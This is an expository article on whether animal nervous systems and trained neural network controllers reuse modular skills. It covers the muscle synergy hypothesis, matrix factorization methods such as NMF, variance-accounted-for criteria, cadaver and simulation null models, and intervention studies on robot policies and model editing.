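# Do trained agents reuse modular skills? Tests from the muscle synergy debate and from neural networks

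## What it means for a controller to reuse a module

A controller turns information about a body and its surroundings into commands that move the body. An animal's nervous system does this for muscles, and a trained neural network can do it for a robot's motors. Neuroscientists and machine learning researchers have both proposed that such controllers assemble movement from a stock of smaller parts, each used in many tasks. The best-known candidate for such a part in neuroscience is the muscle synergy, while machine learning researchers usually call the part a skill. Both ideas have critics, and much of the disagreement is about what would count as evidence that a part exists inside the controller and that several tasks share it.

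### The degrees of freedom problem

A person can reach for a cup with the elbow high or low, and many combinations of muscle force can move the arm along the same path. The Russian neurophysiologist Nikolai Bernstein considered this surplus of options the basic difficulty of coordination. It is now called the degrees of freedom problem. A degree of freedom is any quantity that the controller can set independently, such as the angle of a joint or the activation of a muscle. For example, seven muscles move the human index finger. If a task requires only a certain fingertip force within one plane, it fixes two numbers, but the nervous system has to choose seven, so the task leaves five degrees of freedom undetermined.

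The muscle synergy hypothesis is one answer. A muscle synergy is a fixed pattern of relative activation across several muscles, which the nervous system scales up or down as a unit. One synergy might drive three muscles in the ratio 10 : 5 : 2, so that doubling a single command doubles the activation of all three. If a second synergy includes some of the same muscles, the contributions add. A leg with fourteen muscles and four synergies then needs four commands at each moment instead of fourteen. In *Muscle synergies in neuroscience and robotics*, Alessandro, Delis and colleagues (2013) describe the hypothesis as the claim that the central nervous system encodes a set of synergies and combines them to suit the task. They also note a drawback, which is that the body can then make only the movements that some mixture of its synergies produces.

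It is unclear how much synergies simplify control. In *The neural origin of muscle synergies*, Bizzi and Cheung (2013) argue that synergies are real structures in the nervous system, but they note that frogs use some synergies in several behaviours and others in only one or a few. Across everything an animal can do, synergies might therefore outnumber muscles. Bizzi and Cheung defend a simplification within a single task, where a handful of synergies leaves a much smaller space of commands to search. *Frequency-specific intermuscular coherence of synergistic muscles during an isometric force generation task* (November 2025) lists several lines of support for a neural origin but still calls the neural mechanisms unclear.

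### Policies, options and skills

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using a numerical reward to measure success. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, for turning observations into actions. A plain policy picks one small action at a time, and nothing in that format divides behaviour into skills.

Options add such a division. An option is a sub-policy with a rule for when it may start and a rule for when it hands back control. A "grasp the handle" option might start only when the hand is near a handle, run the finger motors for a second or so, and stop once the fingers hold firm. A higher-level policy then chooses what comes next. In their survey *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) compare options to subroutines, which a programmer can call without needing to know how they work inside. Much of their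 appeal is the promise that skills an agent learns in one setting will be useful in others.

According to the same survey, single-step actions alone can always express an optimal policy, so even an agent that performs superbly may contain no skills. If the designer built in components for options (as in option-critic, a method that learns options from reward), we can at least point to the parts. When an ordinary policy network controls a robot, "it has a grasping skill" at first only describes what the robot does.

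The description is true of the controller's internals as well only if the controller contains a module, meaning a part that does one job and that someone could use, change or remove with little effect on other jobs. Reuse means that the same internal part, not a copy of it, does the same job in more than one task or context. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, treat specialization and reuse as separate properties, and a network can have specialization without reuse.

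The part can also be a subspace, meaning a set of directions in a network's joint activity that need not line up with single neurons. Suppose two neurons respond in both of two tasks, but only their sum matters for one task and only their difference for the other. Silencing either neuron hurts both tasks, but removing the sum from their joint activity hurts only the first. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, search for modules of this kind.

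### Four claims under one word

To call something a synergy or a skill can mean any of the following, and often means all of them at once:

1. Low dimensionality: a few patterns reproduce most of the recorded activity.
2. Recurrence: the same patterns turn up in different tasks.
3. Shared cause: one internal part produces the pattern in every task where it turns up.
4. Transfer: having that part makes new tasks easier to learn.

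Each needs its own evidence. Low dimensionality is the easiest to show and supports the least. Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, separates a weak principle, on which reducing recordings to a few dimensions is a convenient tool, from a strong principle, on which it reveals how neural circuits compute. The same recording can be interpreted either way. Researchers also disagree about what counts as low. In one recording of about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex, 128 dimensions accounted for about 86% of the variance. The team that made the recording considered 128 high, but Humphries points out that it is roughly 1% of the maximum.

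Recurrence can come from the body's mechanics, which are present in every task, though it still seems to be stronger evidence than low dimensionality because an accident of one task is unlikely to recur in another. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas (2012), in *Challenges and New Approaches to Proving the Existence of Muscle Synergies*, simulated muscles that each resisted stretching independently, with no command that grouped them. The activity still reduced to a few patterns, and patterns from one posture still fitted another. So low dimensionality and recurrence can both hold while shared cause is false. Bizzi and Cheung accept that biomechanics can produce such couplings, and rest their case mainly on what happens when experimenters stimulate the nervous system or when disease or surgery damages it. This is the right kind of evidence, because shared cause is a claim about what would happen if the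 part were different.

Testing for transfer requires a learning experiment, and transfer and shared cause can each occur without the other. A shared part can hinder the agent on a new task. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door, where the agent needs an unusual push and jiggle that a more flexible policy might find. A controller could also learn a new task quickly by copying an old routine to a new place and adjusting the copy, which is transfer without reuse. Bizzi and Cheung cite an experiment in which people adapted much faster to a perturbation when they could compensate just by retuning their existing synergies. This is good evidence for transfer, but less direct evidence about whether a single neural part produces each synergy.

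### One routine or two copies

Two hypothetical robot arms, agents A and B, have each learned to drop a can into a bin and to pull open a drawer. Both tasks require the gripper to close. Agent A uses a single "close the gripper" routine in both tasks, while agent B has two identical copies of the routine, one for each task. In normal operation, the two agents send the same commands to their motors.

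Now suppose an analyst records those commands and factorizes them, which means approximating the table of recorded activity by combinations of a few basic patterns. Both agents produce the same table, so the analyst will get the same result for A and B with any algorithm and any amount of recording. The analyst will correctly find a gripper-closing pattern that recurs across the tasks, but this doesn't show whether one part or two produced it.

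Interventions can tell the agents apart:

| Test | Agent A (one routine) | Agent B (two copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Factorize the motor commands | Closing pattern in both tasks | Closing pattern in both tasks |
| Damage one site that holds the routine | Both tasks fail | One task fails |
| Retrain the grip in one task | Grip changes in both tasks | Grip changes in that task only |

Suppose the gripper keeps crushing the can, and a trainer teaches it to close more softly. Agent A's grip on the drawer handle also softens, perhaps enough to slip off, while agent B's grip on the handle stays the same.

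Results from real controllers are harder to interpret. Cutting the cable to the gripper's motor spoils both tasks in both agents, although the cable only carries the command. So if damaging a site spoils two tasks, the experimenter still has to show that the site produces the closing command and that other jobs, such as moving the arm, survive the damage. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that models sometimes run several imperfect copies of a mechanism in parallel. If a spare copy takes over, damage to a shared routine may have no visible effect. Retraining may also leave the routine unchanged and add a correction somewhere else, in which case the drawer grip stays the same even in agent A.

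The standard test for modules can also fail to show whether a controller reuses them. Saha and colleagues describe neuroscience's gold standard as a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs task A and spares task B, and damage to another part does the reverse. Agent B gives a perfect double dissociation between the can and the drawer, but it does not reuse its gripper routine, because it has separable machinery for the two tasks. The sign of reuse is that a single lesion removes the same ingredient from both tasks and leaves their other ingredients intact.

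Some real networks resemble Agent B. Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, each sum modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for the two pairs. The networks could have used a single adder for both. The researchers then froze the trained weights and learned a mask for each pair that kept or dropped each weight, with a penalty that favored dropping weights that sum did not need. Deleting the weights needed for the first pair cut accuracy on that pair to 20% in a feedforward network and 2% in an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Accuracy on the second pair stayed at 94% in the feedforward network and 100% in the LSTM. When the LSTM received one pair at a time, and so could have used the same weights for both, the deletion left accuracy at 4% on the first pair and 96% on the second.

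These networks had learned addition twice. Sharing depended more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on whether the operation was the same. Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing data to a common part is hard to learn when the same weights must also transform the data. The networks were small, and the 2020 result does not generalize to all later networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports growing evidence that language models reuse components across tasks.

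### Prediction, editing and removal

Whether a controller uses one part or several matters once it leaves familiar conditions. In familiar scenes, a single placing routine that takes the basket's position as an input produces similar behaviour to a separate stored path for each scene. If someone moves the basket, the routine should still work, but the stored paths will not. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. One policy reliably put a can of soup into a basket, but when the experimenters moved the basket five centimetres, the soup ended up on the floor.

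To find out why, they recorded a policy's internal activity during one task and injected it while the policy faced a different scene. The model π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. In trials on a physical arm, they moved the target object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during recording. In all 50 trials the gripper went to the old position and closed there, sometimes on nothing. The injection overwrites activity in the part of the network that generates actions, so some replay is unsurprising however the policy works. Two other models followed the injected task far less often (52.1% and 57.0%). The trials with the moved object are clearer evidence. In some of these policies, the apparent pick-and-place skill seems to be a path tied to fixed coordinates.

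However, a recurring internal pattern can predict a network's behavior without being the mechanism behind it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. The training strings fitted two rules equally well, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and the other requiring proper nesting. All the models scored at least 99% on strings of that type, but they differed on strings where the two rules give different answers. Attention patterns on the familiar strings predicted which models would follow the nesting rule. Yet when the researchers ablated the attention heads that produced these patterns, they found that some of the heads worked against that rule.

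Editing a module requires more than a symptom of reuse. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model edited to change the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The model answered Hartford when asked for the capital of Spain, but still answered Madrid when asked for the capital of the country where Picasso held citizenship. Their explanation is that the model retrieves the fact from shallow layers for the direct question and from deeper layers for the two-step one, and that the edit reached only the shallow layers.

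He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, measured the gap in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. After an edit to layer 5, the model gave the new fact in 79.7% of direct questions but answered only 3.9% of the questions that used the fact as a second step. Writing the same fact into six layers raised these figures to 91.6% and 39.8%, but a score for leaving related facts unchanged fell from 76.3 to 17.0. The depth of the edit does not fully explain the failure, because an edit to layer 20 alone reached only 10.0% on the two-step questions. A fact is not a motor skill, but editing one raises the same practical problem as agent B, because a change at one site does not reach every use.

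Removal raises the same difficulty with higher stakes, as when a developer wants to delete dangerous knowledge from a model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to train a network so that chosen knowledge collects in a dedicated portion, which the developer can then set to zero while leaving the rest mostly intact. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) notes that methods of this kind require training from scratch, because ordinary pretraining spreads the knowledge across the parameters.

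## Extracting synergies from recorded activity

Most of the evidence for muscle synergies starts with electromyography (EMG), the recording of electrical activity in muscles. An experimenter records from, say, a dozen leg muscles while someone walks and puts the data in a table with one row per muscle and one column per moment. Factorization then reduces the table to a few basic patterns. Researchers have applied similar methods to the movements of trained robots and to the activity of the artificial neurons in their policies.

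### The linear model

At a single moment, the model is

$$m = Wc$$

Here $m$ lists the activation of every recorded muscle. Each column of $W$ is one synergy, and its entries show how strongly that synergy drives each muscle. For example, the earlier 10 : 5 : 2 synergy is a column containing those three numbers. The list $c$ contains the commands, or recruitment coefficients, that scale the synergies.

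For a whole recording, the model becomes $M = WC + E$, where $M$ is the full table, $C$ holds the commands at every moment, and $E$ is the remainder that the synergies do not reproduce. With 14 muscles, 4 synergies and 1,000 moments, $M$ has 14,000 entries, while $W$ and $C$ together have 4,056.

This is the spatial model, in which the muscle groupings in $W$ stay fixed and the commands vary. The temporal model fixes the time courses in $C$ and lets the muscle weights vary. For one recording, both models are the same product of two tables. They differ only when an analyst compares several recordings and must decide which table the recordings share.

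Time-varying synergies build timing into the pattern itself:

$$m(t)=\sum_i c_i\,w_i(t-\tau_i)$$

Each $w_i$ is now a short sequence of activity across the muscles, such as a burst in the thigh followed 50 milliseconds later by a burst in the calf. The controller sets only the sequence's size $c_i$ and onset $\tau_i$. Ebied, Kinney-Lang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Matrix Factorisation Approaches for Muscle Synergy Extraction*, call this the more compact description, but most recent studies use the spatial model, partly because some experiments suggest that the muscles in a synergy switch on together. The choice of model can change both the number and the structure of the synergies, according to a survey of methods by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Toward Robust and Reliable Muscle Synergy Analysis*.

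### Non-negative matrix factorization

The analyst knows $M$ and has to find both $W$ and $C$. The usual tool is non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which allows no negative entries in either table. The constraint suits muscles, which can be silent but cannot be less than silent, and it prevents one synergy from cancelling another. Raw EMG swings above and below zero, so researchers first filter it, make all the values positive, smooth it and usually rescale each muscle. The factorization then runs as follows:

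1. Choose the number of synergies.
2. Fill $W$ and $C$ with random positive numbers.
3. Update every entry of $C$, then every entry of $W$, by the rule below.
4. Repeat step 3 until the squared error stops falling.
5. Start again from other random numbers several times, and keep the best fit.

The standard update rule, which comes from Lee and Seung, is

$$C \leftarrow C\circ\frac{W^{T}M}{W^{T}WC},\qquad W \leftarrow W\circ\frac{MC^{T}}{WCC^{T}}$$

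The circle and the fraction bar denote entry-by-entry multiplication and division. Each numerator measures how strongly a synergy or command matches the recording, and each denominator measures how strongly it matches the current reconstruction. If the reconstruction is too weak, the ratio is above 1 and the entry grows, while a reconstruction that is too strong makes the entry shrink. Entries that start positive never become negative, because each update multiplies them by a positive ratio.

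Step 5 matters because the procedure can settle on a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. Soomro, Conforto and colleagues compared random starting values with two other kinds on simulated and real EMG. Chen and colleagues reported that sparse starting values gave the best reconstruction.

Other algorithms allow negative numbers and impose a different constraint. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the patterns to be at right angles to one another and ranks them by the variance they capture. Independent component analysis looks for statistically independent commands. A constraint is needed because the equation $M = WC$ alone has infinitely many solutions.

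### One recording, two solutions

Non-negativity often fails to narrow these down to one. Take four muscles, P, Q, R and S, recorded at four moments:

| Muscle | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| S | 3 | 6 | 9 | 15 |

Two synergies reproduce this table exactly, in at least two ways:

| | Separate groups | Blended groups |
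|---|---|---|
| First synergy (P, Q, R, S) | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 4, 2, 1, 3 |
| Second synergy (P, Q, R, S) | 0, 0, 1, 3 | 2, 1, 2, 6 |
| Commands to the first, moments 1 to 4 | 2, 1, 3, 4 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Commands to the second, moments 1 to 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 0, 1, 1, 2 |

At moment 4, for example, muscle S is at 15. Separate groups give 5 × 3, and blended groups give 1 × 3 + 2 × 6.

The update rule can arrive at either the separate or the blended groups. Suppose $W$ already holds the separate groups and both commands at moment 1 start at 1. The ratios are 10/5 for the first command and 10/10 for the second, so the commands become 2 and 1, which is an exact fit. If $W$ had started with the blended groups, the algorithm could have fitted the recording equally well while keeping them.

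The two solutions describe different controllers. If the separate groups were real parts of a nervous system, destroying the first would silence P and Q and leave R and S unaffected. If the blended groups were real, destroying the first would weaken all four muscles. The table gives no reason to prefer either prediction.

More varied data would help resolve the ambiguity, which arises because both groups are active at every moment. If the data also included one moment with only P and Q active and another with only R and S active, the blended solution would need negative commands. Only the separate groups would fit exactly, apart from trivial changes such as doubling a synergy and halving its commands. This is one reason the range of tasks matters. Augenstein and colleagues, whose work Chen and colleagues review, found that sampling too few reaching directions changed the composition of the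 extracted synergies.

### Choosing the number of synergies

The analyst also has to choose how many synergies to extract. The usual guide is variance accounted for (VAF), the share of recorded activity that the synergies reproduce:

$$\mathrm{VAF}=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}E_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}^2}$$

The sums run over all muscles $i$ and all moments $j$. Restricting them to one muscle gives a local VAF, which can show that the synergies reproduce that muscle badly even when the total VAF is high. Because the formula measures activity from zero rather than from each muscle's average, a muscle with steady background activity can score highly even if the synergies miss most of its variation.

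Analysts commonly choose the smallest number of synergies that reaches a VAF of 90%, though published thresholds commonly range from 80% to 95%. For the four-muscle table, the 90% rule would give one synergy, even though two generated the data. The best single synergy reaches a VAF of 98.6%, with every muscle above 96%, because the two commands mostly rise and fall together.

Other rules use the shape of the curve of VAF against the number of synergies. The analyst may look for an elbow, where the gain from adding another synergy drops sharply, or for the point where the curve becomes straight, assuming that the straight part is noise. Information criteria instead penalise each model for its extra parameters. The penalty can depend on the number of independent samples, which in smoothed EMG is far smaller than the total number of samples. Chen and colleagues recommend approximating it as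 $N(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$, where $N$ is the total number of samples and $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbouring ones. At a correlation of 0.98, a thousand samples are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

These choices help explain why studies of healthy people walking have reported from two to six synergies. Lencioni and colleagues found four in 58% of their 12 healthy subjects and three in the rest. The split was similar among 17 people with multiple sclerosis, so in that sample the count did little to distinguish the two groups.

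The activity that a good fit leaves out may also matter. Barradas and colleagues found information about movement in what remained after synergies had accounted for 90% of the variance. *Modularity in motor control* (d'Avella, Giese and colleagues, 2015) describes a related disagreement. De Rugy and colleagues found in simulations that replacing muscle activity with its synergy approximation led to substantial errors in the direction or size of the force. But Berger and d'Avella found that synergies could produce target forces as accurately as individual muscles.

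### Patterns that recur across behaviours

The best-known evidence that the same patterns serve many movements comes from a series of frog experiments reviewed by Alessandro and colleagues. Tresch and colleagues touched the skin of the hindlimb, recorded the reflexes, and found that a small set of spatial synergies could generate many of the muscle patterns. D'Avella and colleagues found that a few time-varying synergies accounted for kicks in different directions, and that the frogs' use of each synergy followed the movement of the leg. D'Avella and Bizzi later extended the analysis to jumping, swimming and walking, and found the mix of shared and behaviour-specific synergies already mentioned.

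People show similar overlap. In *Common muscle synergies for balance and walking*, Chvatal and Ting (2013) moved the surface under people who were standing or walking. Most of the synergies people used to balance while standing also appeared when they balanced while walking, and most of the balance synergies appeared in undisturbed walking too. Chvatal and Ting take this to suggest that balance and walking share neural circuits.

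However, the tasks also share mechanical demands. *Shared and Task-Specific Muscle Synergies during Normal Walking and Slipping* (2017) states that if two tasks include the same mechanical sub-task, such as supporting the body on one leg, a common synergy is likely to appear in both. As with the gripper routine and its copies, comparing muscle patterns cannot show whether one neural part or several produce the common synergy.

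The recordings of natural frog behaviour and the balance experiments did not change any proposed module. Moving the floor disturbs the body and the senses, and the whole nervous system responds. In one frog experiment, the experimenters did intervene on the nervous system by cutting off sensory signals from the hindlimb. Bizzi and Cheung report that the synergies for locomotion persisted. This counts against the idea that synergies come only from reflexes, in which stretching one muscle triggers others. It does not show whether one central circuit or several produce each synergy.

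Claims that a pattern recurs need care, because two lists of positive numbers tend to resemble each other by chance. *The number and choice of muscles impact the results of muscle synergy analyses* (Steele, Tresch and Perreault, 2013) reports simulations in which synergies of five muscles had an average similarity of 0.63 by chance alone, where 1 is a perfect match. A similarity of 0.8 between a jumping synergy and a swimming synergy would therefore be much weaker evidence of a shared pattern with five muscles than with thirty.

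### Tests on data with known synergies

Nobody knows the true synergies in real EMG, so researchers test algorithms on synthetic data. They choose synergies, generate EMG from them, add noise and check whether the algorithm recovers those synergies.

In 2006, Tresch and colleagues tested several algorithms on simulated data built from known synergies. Most of the algorithms, but not PCA, recovered the synergies well. Synergies with weak or correlated commands were hard to identify with any method. The algorithms also gave similar results on experimental data. Bizzi and Cheung argue from this agreement that synergies probably reflect basic aspects of muscle activation rather than the assumptions of one algorithm.

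The first half of that inference is sound, because an artifact of the ban on negative numbers should vanish under an algorithm that permits them. But all the algorithms start from the same table and assume that synergies add linearly. If the mechanics of a leg make two muscles work together, every algorithm will find the pair. The synthetic data was also built to contain synergies, so success on it shows that an algorithm can find synergies when they exist but doesn't measure how often it reports synergies that aren't there.

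To find out when synergy recovery fails, Ebied and colleagues built synthetic datasets, each from four synergies with real EMG envelopes as the commands. They varied the number of recorded channels (4, 8 or 12), the noise, and whether the synergies were sparse, meaning that each involved only some of the muscles. Sparse synergies and extra channels made recovery easier. NMF outperformed the other methods when there were more channels than synergies. With four channels for four synergies, a method that uses correlations across time delays did best, but it still performed poorly.

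The advantage of sparsity fits the four-muscle example, where zeros in the separate groups make a unique solution possible once the data are varied enough. NMF may also miss real synergies if they overlap heavily or if the nervous system usually recruits them together. Chen and colleagues cite a test of this by Burkholder and colleagues, who used a model of a cat's hindlimb with 31 muscles. Mechanical constraints in the model made the underlying synergies unrecognizable.

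Flexible modern methods still have this problem. Brambilla and colleagues compared 16 autoencoders (neural networks that compress data and then reconstruct it), and the type that reconstructed the data most accurately produced uninterpretable synergies.

### Muscles, filters and normalization

Surface electrodes can't reach deep muscles, and a recording session allows only a limited number of channels. Studies of the human arm typically record between 8 and 19 muscles, although more than twenty may contribute. To test how much this matters, Steele and colleagues simulated an arm with 30 muscles pushing with a force of ten newtons in 1,000 directions. They extracted four synergies from all 30 muscles as a reference, then repeated the extraction on random subsets of 5 to 29 muscles, with up to 1,000 subsets of each size.

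With five muscles, the average similarity to the reference was 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect match. The standard deviation was 0.54, so some subsets did no better than chance. Average similarity rose above 0.8 only with more than ten muscles. Choosing the strongest muscles, or those that dominated the reference synergies, increased similarity.

Synergies extracted from only the eight muscles used in an earlier experiment on people grouped the muscles differently from synergies extracted from all 30. With eight muscles, one synergy combined parts of the shoulder's deltoid muscle with part of the chest muscle, and the deltoid dominated another. Neither feature appeared when all 30 were included. The force directions for which the synergies were most active also shifted by 12 to 75 degrees.

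Small sets of muscles also inflate VAF, since a few synergies can reproduce the activity of five muscles more easily than that of thirty. Real recordings show the same effect. Steele and colleagues cite a study of the index finger in which Valero-Cuevas and colleagues recorded every muscle involved. That study needed more synergies, and each set accounted for less of the variance, than studies that recorded only some of the muscles. Other simulations suggest that the main patterns are less sensitive to the number of muscles. In one arm model, going from 12 muscles to 32 added a synergy but left the core synergies almost unchanged, with a similarity above 0.97.

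The results also depend on how researchers process the signal. In a single walking dataset, Ortega-Auriol and colleagues found either four or five synergies depending on how they rescaled the muscle signals. Zhao and colleagues tried 225 combinations of processing and factorization on recordings from 135 runners, and the rescaling method affected the structure of the synergies more than the smoothing filter did. Noise can increase the estimated number of synergies. In another reaching experiment, the researchers found the most synergies when they joined repeated trials end to end and the fewest when they averaged them.

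Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that synergies have "conditional stability", which seems fair. Several studies found similar synergies across changes in posture, load and arm position. The patterns are usually more repeatable than the number of synergies, which is a problem for any theory that treats that number as a fact about the nervous system.

### Synergy measures in trained agents

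For a trained agent, a researcher can record every state and action, so missing muscles are not a problem. The main measure so far is the synergy level, which Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues (2026), in *SynIL*, attribute to Chai and Hayashibe (2020). It removes the need to pick a number of synergies by averaging over all of them:

$$\zeta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}R^2_n$$

$R^2_n$ is the share of variance that the first $n$ principal components reproduce, and $N$ is the number of degrees of freedom. With four degrees of freedom, if one component captures 90% of the variance, two capture 97%, three 99% and all four 100%, the level is 0.965. If all four degrees of freedom vary equally and independently, the shares are 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, so the level is as high as 0.625 even though there is no coordination.

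Chai and Hayashibe found that the synergy level of simulated agents rose during deep reinforcement learning, an early sign that coordination can emerge in a policy not designed around synergies. The finding is based on how the agents moved during training, not on removing or altering any part of a policy. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that an untrained agent acts almost at random, and that learning makes its states and actions more regular, so fewer dimensions are needed to describe them. The same rise would occur in a policy with no reusable parts.

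SynIL uses the measure to train a robot policy on recorded demonstrations of mixed quality, without labels marking which are good. The method cuts each demonstration into short segments, computes the synergy level of each, and adds a term for the amount of movement, because a robot that stands still would otherwise score as perfectly coordinated. A network then converts these scores into a reward for each action, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses that reward to train the policy on the recordings.

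On nine datasets from simulated walking and hopping robots, the correlation between the estimated and true rewards ranged from 0.53 to 0.996 and exceeded 0.8 on seven. In a task where people had steered a simulated arm to move a can, SynIL succeeded in 94% of trials, compared with 57% for a policy that copied all the demonstrations equally. SynIL did worse than equal copying on one of the hopping datasets. Tanaka and colleagues set the weight of the movement term by checking which value correlated best with the true reward, so the procedure relied partly on labels.

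These results suggest that coordination is a useful, if imperfect, sign of skill, but they aren't evidence of modules in the demonstrator. Although SynIL changes what a new policy learns from, the study didn't intervene on any policy's internals. The segments it analysed contain states as well as actions, so the physics of the robot's body contributes to the score. Tanaka and colleagues also point out that a repetitive failure can be highly coordinated, while a successful recovery from a stumble can need many dimensions.

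In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) trained a single policy network to make a simulated four-legged robot walk, then turn on the spot, then bob up and down, and repeated the cycle 50 times. Control robots practised only one behaviour for the same number of phases. After each phase, the researchers fed the network a fixed set of states and measured which neurons were active together. They linked neurons whose activity had a similarity of at least 0.7 and took the largest connected group in each layer as the candidate for a stable core, which they call the "self".

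When the robot switched behaviour, this core changed about 17 percentage points less than the other neurons on the study's measure. It settled at roughly 80 of the 150 neurons in the first layer and 30 in the second. The control robots had much smaller groups and a weaker separation. The same pattern appeared in a six-legged robot and a robotic arm.

Group size may explain some of the gap. The researchers scored persistence by pairing each neuron with its closest counterpart in the next version of the network. A neuron from a group of 80 with similar activity has many close candidates, so it will tend to have a good match regardless of its function.

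Unlike the work on synergy levels, this study included interventions. While the robot learned a new behaviour, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues froze the incoming weights of either core neurons or an equal number of other neurons. The robot performed better when the core was frozen, by a median of 1.6% over 594 matched pairs. In a separate experiment they scrambled up to 40 neurons per layer, and scrambling the core did more harm than scrambling other neurons, by a median of 0.6% over 504 pairs. When they resampled the pairs, the freezing result kept the expected direction 93% of the time and the scrambling result 91%. A rank-based comparison gave stronger support, above 99%.

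The effects are small and concern how well the robot learns its next behaviour. They do not show that damaging the core removes one shared ingredient, such as keeping the body level, from walking, turning and bobbing, which would be the sign of reuse. The study gives good evidence that a group of neurons stays active together across behaviours, and modest evidence that the group matters for learning.

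### From description to cause

Steele and colleagues compared sets of muscles using a simulated arm with no synergies in its controller. For each direction of force, an optimizer set the 30 muscles individually to minimize the sum of their squared activations. Four synergies still accounted for 88% of the variance in these activations, and five accounted for 92%. With the eight muscles of the earlier experiment on people, the model's synergies had a similarity of 0.72 to those of the human subjects, not significantly below the 0.79 between subjects. D'Avella and colleagues, who work on synergies themselves, accept that low dimensionality could be a by-product of optimization and the constraints of the task. Cadaver experiments and other optimal control models raise the same doubt.

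A compact description of muscle activity can be useful without being the mechanism that produces it. Camardella and colleagues reduced a set of 15 arm muscles to between six and eight and could still estimate the force of a person's arm about as well as with the full set, which is useful for someone building a prosthesis. But the synergies from the reduced sets had a similarity of only 0.74 to 0.78 to the originals, so a useful prediction does not show which set of synergies is the real one.

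A larger table or a better algorithm can show which patterns describe the activity most compactly, but neither can distinguish controllers that produce the same table, such as the two gripper agents. Sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into many rarely active patterns, have the same limitation. Finding out whether a pattern has a single cause requires changing something in the controller or comparing the controller with a system known to have no modules.

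## Simulated bodies and controllers that show synergies without modules

A null model is a system known to lack the proposed modules, used to check whether a test finds modules even when there are none. For muscle synergies, the null model can be a cadaver hand with motors in place of muscles, or a simulated body whose controller sets every muscle separately. If factorization finds the same few patterns in such a system as in living people, those patterns are weak evidence that people's nervous systems contain modules.

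### A hand without a nervous system

Kutch and Valero-Cuevas worked with four cadaver arms. They tied each of the seven tendons that move the index finger to a cord attached to its own computer-controlled motor. The motors kept five newtons of tension on every tendon while an experimenter pushed the fingertip around at random, and the researchers recorded how far each tendon slid. They did this from two starting postures, one more extended and one more flexed.

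A cadaver produces no EMG, so Kutch and Valero-Cuevas calculated the EMG that would follow from a single rule, that each muscle independently resists being stretched:

$$e_i=\max(0,\;g\,\Delta\ell_i)$$

Here $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in length of muscle $i$, and $g$ is a sensitivity that all the muscles share. Each muscle responds only to its own change in length, becoming active when stretched and staying inactive when shortened. Even so, two principal components accounted for more than 80% of the variance in the simulated EMG in every specimen and posture. Exponential and S-shaped relations between stretch and activity gave similar results.

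The reason is geometrical. A muscle's moment arm at a joint is the distance between the joint's axis and the muscle's line of pull, and it determines how much the muscle's length changes when the joint turns. For small movements,

$$\Delta\ell = R\,\Delta q$$

where $\Delta q$ lists the changes in joint angle and $R$ holds the moment arms, with one row per muscle and one column per joint. Suppose muscle A crosses the first of two joints with a moment arm of 4 cm, muscle B crosses the second with 3 cm, and muscle C crosses both with 2 cm at each. If the first joint turns by 0.1 radians and the second by 0.2, A lengthens by 0.4 cm and B by 0.6 cm. C then has to lengthen by 0.6 cm. In any movement, C's change is half of A's plus two thirds of B's. Forty muscles on the same two joints would be no freer, because two numbers would still determine all forty changes.

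The simulated EMG has slightly more dimensions than the length changes because the signal from a shortened muscle is zero rather than negative. In a schematic limb that moved in two dimensions, two components accounted for 96% of the variance instead of all of it.

Kutch and Valero-Cuevas then applied the stretch rule to a computer model of a human leg with 44 muscles. They moved the foot 10 cm in each of 16 directions, and five components accounted for more than 80% of the variance. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas also tested whether the five components from one posture could reconstruct the simulated EMG from others, because some synergy researchers had treated generalization across postures as a sign of neural origin. Over large parts of the leg's workspace, the VAF stayed above 80% for each of the 44 muscles.

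This argument applies best to experiments in which an outside force moves a limb and the muscles react, such as the balance studies with a moving floor. It can't explain the frog locomotor synergies that persisted after experimenters cut off sensory signals from the hindlimb, because the muscles could not have responded to stretch without those signals.

### Forces in every direction

When someone pushes against a fixed object, the limb barely moves, so the stretch rule hardly applies. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas make a separate argument for this case. They fixed the cadaver fingertips to a force sensor and applied either 10 newtons or no force to each tendon, in all 128 combinations. They used the readings to estimate how each tendon contributes to fingertip force. They could then compute every activation pattern that would produce a force of a given size in each of 16 directions within a plane,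 with no sideways force and no twisting.

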